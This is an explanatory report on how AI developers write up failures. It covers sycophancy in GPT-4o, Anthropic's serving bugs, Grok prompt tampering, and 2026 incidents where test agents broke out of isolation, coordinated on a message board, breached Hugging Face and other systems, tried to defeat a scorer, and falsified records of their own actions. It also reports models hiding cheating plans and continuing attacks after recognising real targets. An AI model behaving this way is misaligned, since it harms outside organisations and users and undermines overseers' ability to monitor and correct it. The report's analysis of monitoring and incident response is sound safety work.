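Developers face a similar choice when a model is good at finding and exploiting bugs. Anthropic restricted access to one such model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. In June it released Fable 5 for general use and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. The partners could look for bugs and fix them before attackers had an equally capable model.

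Many defenders had to wait. The American cyberdefence agency CISA got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By November, security professionals could apply to Anthropic for safeguards better suited to their work.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objects that such restrictions may make everyone less safe. His example in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) is a July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse records of the attack, but the safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands, while the attacker was not bound by such rules. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights that they could run themselves.

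Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, wants developers to make strong cyber models widely available while monitoring for abuse. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, and that attackers won't rely much on services that monitor and block them when models with public weights are only a few months behind. Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for malicious cyber activity, however, so some attackers do use monitored services.

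Restricted release makes most sense when a few organisations can protect everyone else. If a browser maker uses Mythos 5 to find a bug, it can send the repair to all its users, who don't need the model. Responding to an intrusion is different because each victim has to examine its own records, often within hours. Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 classify log analysis and incident response as benign, so blocking them is an error even by Anthropic's own standard. Willison's example is therefore a stronger argument for better filters than for giving everyone a model that writes working attacks. If Saxe is right about the gap, though, the vetted defenders have only a few months to use their advantage.

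## How do AI developers write up their product failures in public?

AI developers often publish detailed accounts when a technical bug makes their service worse, and occasionally when a model starts behaving in a way users dislike. They write much less about users who came to harm. The best accounts resemble the blameless postmortems that software companies adapted from aviation.

Six questions, based on what crash investigators and reliability engineers expect of a report, help to judge such an account:

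- **Timeline.** When did the failure begin, when did the developer notice and when did it end?
- **Causes.** Which conditions, besides the trigger, let the failure happen?
- **Detection.** Why did tests and monitoring miss it?
- **Warnings.** Did anyone see a sign of trouble that the developer set aside?
- **Changes.** Which specific repairs has the developer promised?
- **Confirmation.** Has the developer later shown that it made them?

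Nobody can fully answer the last question on the day of publication, but it still matters because a promised repair doesn't protect anyone until it is made.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

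OpenAI explained the failure twice. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up clicks. It had no detailed timeline and did not discuss how the update had passed OpenAI's tests. Simon Willison called it "relatively thin".

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and is far better. The release finished on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

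To explain the causes, OpenAI first describes how it trains a model. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

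An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4, and training starts to favour flattery.

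The results of OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. No test before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. It used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block releases. OpenAI had designed the strictest part of its release process to guard against adversaries, as a security practitioner might, but no adversary caused this failure.

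Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update, which it now calls "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But a good result in the trial with users could not have settled the testers' doubts, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery.

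OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, to test for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates. It had introduced a sycophancy test by August 2025, when it published scores in GPT-5's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model). The scores can't show whether OpenAI now gives testers' impressions more weight, which was the harder promise to keep.

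Willison (2025) compared the second account to a good postmortem of an outage. That account acknowledges risks to mental health and the danger of relying emotionally on a chatbot, but does not describe what happened to any user.

### Three bugs and a privacy rule

In August 2025 users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain of worse answers. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs:

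- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of its requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
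- New code for choosing the next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. Claude sometimes lost the most probable word from its list of candidates. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024, which accidentally hid the deeper fault. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause.

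Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice posted on its status page on 9 September, described the first bug as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem adds that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Both descriptions can be accurate. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being sent to the wrong server, someone who makes 45 requests has a 1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 30% chance of being affected. In practice the chances weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bug affected fewer people but affected them more severely. A developer that reports only the share of requests can make a problem that affects many users sound rare.

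Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also varied by hardware type, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis too. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains that it limits engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore couldn't examine many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. The access limits that security practitioners favour hindered the kind of investigation that safety engineers want.

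Anthropic kept its limits on staff access to users' conversations and promised better tools for investigating the problems users report. That seems sensible, because widening access would create a permanent risk in order to speed up occasional investigations. But users report only the faults they notice, and they can miss a wrong answer that sounds plausible, so Anthropic also needs tests that don't depend on complaints. It promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

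InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) collected engineers' reactions. Clive Chan, who worked at the rival OpenAI, praised Anthropic's write-up. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code, and complained that Anthropic's answer was to rely more on evaluations. Hearn could make this criticism because Anthropic had published enough technical detail.

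### xAI blames an employee

In 2025 xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, twice attributed its chatbot Grok's behavior to an unapproved change by one person. In February, Grok briefly stopped using sources that said Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had worked at OpenAI.

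In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had altered Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. It said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policies (Newsday, 2025). It also said the change had bypassed its usual review (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). xAI did not name the employee responsible. NDTV (2025) quotes a reply in which Grok said a "rogue employee" had tampered with its instructions, but Grok was responding to xAI's statement, so this is hardly independent evidence.

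xAI may have been right to treat the May change as misconduct. James Reason's account of just culture allows punishment for people who knowingly break a sound procedure, and a security practitioner would call such an employee an insider threat. But an explanation that ends with the employee doesn't show how one person could alter a public chatbot in the middle of the night without anyone else's approval. The February episode had already raised that question. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) notes the resemblance, which xAI's statement did not mention.

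xAI promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, to set up a monitoring team that works around the clock, and to publish Grok's instructions. It did publish them, so outsiders could confirm at least one of its repairs.

xAI's next failure came from a change it made itself. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a July instruction for Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. That week Grok also praised Hitler in public posts. In its apology, xAI gave a fuller technical explanation than before, saying that faulty code had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. It also identified instructions that had contributed. Because xAI had authorised the change, a stricter check on unauthorised changes would not have prevented the failure.

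### Anthropic again, seven months later

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, is the most telling product write-up of 2026 because readers can compare it with the September postmortem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the complaints were confusing because three unrelated changes had affected different users at different times.

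On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code thought by default, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its text between actions to 25 words, and withdrew that instruction four days later.

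The bug had passed reviews by people and software and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week. The word limit had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic discovered the damage only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing the instructions line by line, and found a 3% drop on one of them.

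Anthropic's promises follow closely from these causes. More employees will use the same version of Claude Code as customers, and Anthropic will test every change to its standing instructions on each model. It will introduce changes gradually if they might make Claude less capable.

Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is true of the model itself but not very reassuring to customers, who experience the model and its settings together. Two of the three changes were deliberate product choices, and Anthropic had found in its own tests that the March setting made Claude slightly less capable in exchange for speed. It had told users about that setting and later called it the wrong trade-off.

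The account also does not mention the evaluations Anthropic promised in September, although the company's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic may still have kept its promise, since the earlier bugs were in its servers and the new faults were in the software around the model. The new evaluations may not have covered Claude Code. A short progress report on the September promises would have told readers whether Anthropic had built the evaluations and what they covered.

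Fortune (2026) quotes users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses, and one who appreciated the postmortem but doubted that the company had fixed everything. Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of a software consultancy, pointed out to LeadDev that the postmortem came about seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic published this full account within days of the last fix, but it could have issued a preliminary one sooner, as crash investigators do within 30 days.

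| | OpenAI, first account | OpenAI, second account | Anthropic, September 2025 | xAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | No | Yes | Yes | Start only | Yes |
| Causes beyond the trigger | No | Yes | Yes | Bypassed review only | Yes |
| Why detection failed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Missed warnings | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Named changes | Mostly general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
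| Later confirmation | Partly, through GPT-5's scores | Partly, through GPT-5's scores | Not in the April 2026 account | Partly, through published instructions | Some tools ready at publication |

None of the five accounts assigns each repair an owner and a deadline, as Google's handbook advises.

### Why harm to users gets less space

Write-ups of technical failures can be routine. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) explains in a few sentences that mismatched server settings caused about two hours of trouble. Not every outage gets an explanation. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the three companies identified no common cause for failures on 3 September 2026.

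Litigation is probably the main reason harm to users gets less attention. A developer can make up for a month of poor service with apologies and credit. In April, for example, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits. But if a developer described how its chatbot had encouraged someone to starve, that person's lawyers could use the account against it. The developer would also need to protect the person's privacy, and it might not know what they did after closing the app, which makes such harm much harder to count than misrouted requests.

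The risk of helping attackers is a weaker reason to keep failures private. Attackers gain little from reading about a routing bug that Anthropic has fixed. They could learn more from an account of how a user got round a safeguard, but that doesn't justify silence about sycophancy, which harms people without any attack.

A company that explains a difficult compiler fault also improves its reputation among engineers, some of whom may apply for a job there. It earns less admiration for describing how its chatbot reinforced someone's delusions. Candour about dangerous behaviour can even look like boasting about a model's power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that OpenAI kept one frank write-up of a misaligned model off its official social media account because it worried about seeming to promote itself.

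### What readers can learn from a selective record

Other developers can learn from even a selective record. They can add a test for sycophancy without first releasing a sycophantic model, and check whether their staff use the same software as their customers. A published promise also gives outsiders something to hold the company to, as Anthropic's September promises did in April.

The record misleads anyone who uses it to judge which failures are common. Suppose a developer has 60 technical failures and 40 cases of harm to users in a year. If it writes up 30 of the technical failures and two of the harms, harm will seem to make up about 6% of the problems when the true share is 40%. Even if every account is accurate, readers will conclude that AI products mostly fail through bugs that engineers can reverse in a few days.

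These write-ups are therefore good evidence of how failures happen, but not of how often. Developers could improve them by deciding beforehand which failures require a public account, as Google's handbook tells teams to do for internal postmortems. OpenAI has partly done this in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The framework explains which examples the company will disclose and what each report will contain. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the company is also introducing a process for reporting such problems internally. However, the framework is voluntary and concerns misaligned models, so it may not cover cases where a user was harmed while the model worked as its developer intended.

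### Being blameless about a model

The usual reason for keeping a postmortem blameless is that people who fear losing their jobs leave out details. That reason doesn't apply directly to a model, but calling a model careless or deceitful still does little to explain a failure. Under Reason's substitution test, a model would almost never be to blame, because another copy with the same instructions would probably behave in much the same way. Its behaviour is a property of the system, so investigators have to look for the cause in its training, its instructions and the tools it could use.

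A model's apology doesn't replace that work. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken, but the access token and the missing delay were the useful explanation. Punishing a model can also hide evidence, as it does with people. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. It learned to leave out the plan and often went on cheating.

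OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how a developer can properly explain a model's behaviour, in a low-stakes case. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in odd places. Responses in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins appeared about 78 times as often per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned them.

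That did not explain why goblins also appeared in other personalities. OpenAI found that mentions rose there by nearly the same proportion during training, so the habit was spreading. Training on some of the models' own answers also reinforced it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and developed the same habit.

OpenAI's account begins with models "developing a strange habit", which leaves out what people did to cause it. Later, OpenAI writes that "we unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" for the metaphors that made up this habit. That sentence is more useful because it identifies something that people did and can change. Without it, the blameless language would have hidden a training decision. OpenAI's two accounts of sycophancy in GPT-4o differ in a similar way. In the first, OpenAI says the model "skewed" towards agreement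 after the company relied too much on short-term feedback. In the second, OpenAI also admits that it released the update despite its testers' doubts.

Developers can describe the decisions behind a failure without naming or punishing the engineer who made them. They need to explain what the team chose, what it knew at the time and who had the authority to choose differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI for leaving its employees' reasoning out of a report on agents that broke out of a test. OpenAI's account of the rise in goblin mentions has a smaller gap of the same kind. The company noticed in November 2025 that mentions of goblins had risen by 175%, and decided that this was not especially alarming. That decision was reasonable, but OpenAI doesn't explain how large an increase would have prompted it to investigate,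 or who would have decided.

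## What happened in 2026 when AI agents under test broke into outside systems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks, but testing continued, apart from a short break in early July. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found that its models had broken into three other organisations' systems, starting in April.

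### Three warnings and a breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI left off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the most the models could do. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. The agents got around both restrictions through flaws in a software service inside OpenAI's network, then entered Hugging Face's systems using login details exposed online and flaws in those systems.

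According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an internal team saw two things in late May, during earlier training runs: an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the software service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual probing of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

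Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use caused an outage in the service. The next day, responders found evidence of the compromise and treated it as a security incident. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known routes in. On 6 July, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

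The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. It blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but didn't know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected any OpenAI data.

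OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking the company's internal systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its breach. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

### How each profession might have read the signals

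OpenAI has not published the reasoning of the staff who handled these alerts, so the table below is an interpretation based on the habits of the two professions.

| Signal | A safety engineer might see | A security practitioner might see |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: agents exchange messages and reach the internet | A near miss that every team running agents should hear about | A hole in a boundary, and a need to find out what went through it |
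| 27 June: responders trace an alert to a test | A failed control, whoever set off the alarm | An alarm set off by authorised testing |
| 5 July: agents have taken over an internal service | A sign that something in the tests leads agents to break out | An intrusion to contain and clean up |
| 16 July: Hugging Face reports a breach by unknown agents | A reason for every developer to check its own tests | A supplier's breach that may have exposed company data |

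The decision of 27 June is the hardest to judge. Security analysts who trace suspicious scanning to a scheduled penetration test usually close the matter, because the testers have permission and will stop if asked. Tracing the alert to ExploitGym may have been reassuring in the same way. But these agents, unlike hired testers, were already breaking their rules of engagement. A safety engineer would probably have cared less about who caused the scanning than about supposedly isolated agents communicating with each other.

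Sidney Dekker's warning about hindsight applies here too. The on-call staff may have reasoned that little harm could come to a research network that held no customer data, and that stopping would spoil an expensive test. If so, their mistake was not considering harm to other companies.

On 5 July the responders did much of what a security textbook recommends. Blocking the route an intruder used and removing stolen credentials gives defenders time, because a human attacker has to start again and may give up. But the test restarted under the same conditions that had led agents to look for a way out, and a new set of agents found another route within about a day.

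Alignment researchers might easily have taken an agent's odd behaviour in May for one more unintended shortcut to patch, because they work every day with models that often find such shortcuts during training.

Responders connected the June alert to a message board, but OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July incident did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered. In 1974, United Airlines warned its own pilots about a confusing clearance but had no way to warn another airline's pilots, whereas OpenAI's warning failed to get from one team to another within the same company.

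### Two sets of lessons

OpenAI's report has chapters called "Lessons for Security" and "Lessons for Alignment". The security chapter treats the agents much like a group of human intruders. It advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, and to use several independent controls so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

The alignment chapter looks at how training shaped the same agents. Some had been rewarded in training for getting answers in forbidden ways, which made them more likely to do so later. Some of the test's tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that spent longer on a task were also more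 likely to find the board and join in.

One chapter leads to stronger isolation as a fix, and the other to training that rewards an agent for stopping when a task is broken. A safety engineer would want a single chain of causes that included the impossible tasks, the rewards, the shared service and the decision to let the run continue. OpenAI says least about the decision to let the run continue. It limits the report to technical lessons and says it is still reviewing how its staff responded. The National Transportation Safety Board would probably not have published its findings on the Washington collision without examining the Federal Aviation Administration's decisions.

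OpenAI admits that agents' behaviour may "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Its view of the incident changed over the summer. It filed its first announcement under "Security" and described an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late September the company said it had first seen the episode mainly as a cybersecurity breach and had later concluded that it belonged to a wider pattern of misaligned behaviour. The first label probably affected where people looked, because investigating a breach means searching for the way in and the stolen data, whereas investigating misalignment means searching old training runs for similar behaviour.

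OpenAI's outside lawyers also took part, assisted by retained experts including the security company CrowdStrike, an arrangement that can bring legal privilege. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but it uses "should have" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day. Only "should have" admits a failure, though nothing public shows that a lawyer chose the weaker wording.

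OpenAI published quickly by the standards of crash investigators. It released its first account a day after it made the connection and its full report about five weeks later. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure for information that the company still faced in the first week. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

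In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the first announcement, from OpenAI, "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That is a fair description of the tone, since OpenAI used the announcement to stress how capable its models had become and invite defenders to apply for access. It is less fair about the timing, because if OpenAI had waited for a complete investigation, other developers would have had no reason to check their own tests.

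### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

OpenAI's new rules for handling alerts address the decision of 27 June more directly than anything else in the report:

- Automated monitors read agents' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up something worrying.
- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment.
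- If they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers the page.
- A new protocol will set out which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must respond, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

Under the new pause rule, someone has to show that it's safe to continue, whereas in June someone had to argue for stopping. OpenAI is in effect treating the possible harm as so large that even an unlikely danger justifies a pause.

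How well this works will depend on false alarms. The July test launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly setting off a severe alert, a single round would produce about 20 false pages. After clearing a dozen overnight, an engineer may clear the next one too quickly. The 27 June alert might also not have counted as severe, because it came from a network tool rather than a monitor of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says its triggers will include security signals, but in August it was still deciding which ones.

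OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This kind of monitoring existed before July but did not cover these tests. The estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would detect future incidents, because OpenAI made it after studying this incident and improving its monitors' ability to recognise the same kinds of behaviour.

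In September OpenAI added deadlines for telling the public about cases of misalignment. Fried and Sabin report that any employee may flag a suspected case, and that OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay any disclosure. An employee who thinks a case should be disclosed but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This offers some protection against a manager who prefers silence, but the appeal stays inside the company, whereas a pilot can report to NASA.

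### Anthropic searches 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search records of tests in which its own models might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by 24 July had found three incidents it had previously missed. It notified its testing partner and the affected organisations it could reach on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July.

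Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins. Someone who checked 5,000 runs at random would have had about a 19% chance of finding any of the six. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

All three incidents involved test environments connected with Irregular, an outside company that runs such evaluations. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did have access. The models attacked real systems while looking for their assigned target, but they behaved differently when signs appeared that the systems were real:

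- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It eventually recognised each time that the system was real and carried on anyway. It reached several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems ran. Its reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that the surroundings were simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
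- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is a reasonable view. The models had been asked to attack, had false information about where they were, and used a connection that people had left open. None deliberately tried to escape. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that security experts also blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments for that summer's incidents in general.

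Anthropic's own evidence indicates that model behaviour seems to have contributed to the incidents, along with the faulty setup. An open connection can't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company's system. Anthropic also concedes that a human contestant would probably have realised, from the effort Mythos 5 had to make, that the target was no longer part of the exercise. The same mistake about internet access lay behind all three incidents, yet one model stopped and two did not. Anthropic rightly warns against treating this as a controlled comparison, because the scenarios also differed.

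The label determines who has to fix the failure, because operational failures fall to the people who run test environments and alignment failures to the people who train models. Anthropic promises both better controls and more training, which is more sensible than choosing between them.

It also writes that, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", it is making repairs as if the responsibility were its alone. This stretches the term a little, because Anthropic is declining to blame another company, not protecting individual engineers. In avoiding blame, Anthropic reports a misunderstanding about internet access but leaves out what each side had assumed, who was supposed to check and which document was unclear. Another developer would need those details to avoid the same mistake.

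OpenAI had a similar incident with Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), which suggests that the mistake was not unique to Anthropic. A person familiar with the cases said the companies had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also disclosed that models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties during its tests.

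### From a few cases to tens of thousands

The known scale of the problem kept growing. On 28 July OpenAI wrote of "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed login details on other services. On 16 September it disclosed six cases dating back to October 2025, including some in which models had concealed mistakes or uploaded files to public websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September the company had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned agent activity. That category is broader than the one in July, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the July description gave little indication of what OpenAI would later find.

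Some of the later cases affected ChatGPT's users. According to Mills, agents had uploaded to image-hosting sites, under unlisted links, 53 images that users had given ChatGPT. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI had most of the images removed and was still trying to remove the rest. Privacy teams usually fear this kind of harm from an intruder, but here the agents caused it without anyone having attacked them.

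Outsiders contributed to the discoveries too. Transluce, a research organisation, says it uncovered details about OpenAI agents that had breached an Australian government website.

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. This number comes from unnamed sources and includes unsuccessful attempts and tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make models misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. Developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, and if 5% of 400,000 runs contained something an evaluator would flag, there would be 20,000 episodes. Under the OECD's definitions, most of the episodes would be hazards, not incidents.

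The harmless attempts can still be informative, as other near misses are. The agents that reached Hugging Face had been looking for a way to score well on tasks they could not solve, and investigators can search old records for the same behavior. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". OpenAI still regards the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe case it has found.

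Security specialists and AI developers still disagree about the main cause. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that the company had lacked sufficient controls and that its models had also improved faster than it expected. Both explanations can be true, but the lack of controls is easier to act on.

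### What outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR sent two people, and Redwood, which studies how to control AI systems, sent one. METR wants such investigations to become routine. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. The three investigators planned to spend two days at the company but spent six there, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.

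Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that many agents could already produce the correct answers, but thought an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. In their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and so defeat this check, which OpenAI had never switched on. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the agents' attempts to find or steal answers.

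The three investigators had unusually good access. They read records from about 1,300 agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited how many passages of raw reasoning they could quote. The investigators say they marked every important redaction in the text.

The scope was a greater limitation than the redactions. It ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its investigation. The on-call decision of 27 June fell within those dates, but the agreed questions covered only the agents and the test. As a result, OpenAI had independent people check what its models did, but the only public account of how its staff responded comes from the company itself.

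The evidence was also hard to assess, because some of these agents had practised falsifying records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately rely on. The two findings may concern different kinds of record, but neither document reconciles them. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

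The records were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made errors and sometimes described malicious acts too charitably. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

They also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The National Transportation Safety Board doesn't face this pressure because it doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash.

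*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) makes a stronger form of this complaint. It argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too many personal ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't show that its findings are wrong, and METR has published some that were unfavourable to Anthropic.

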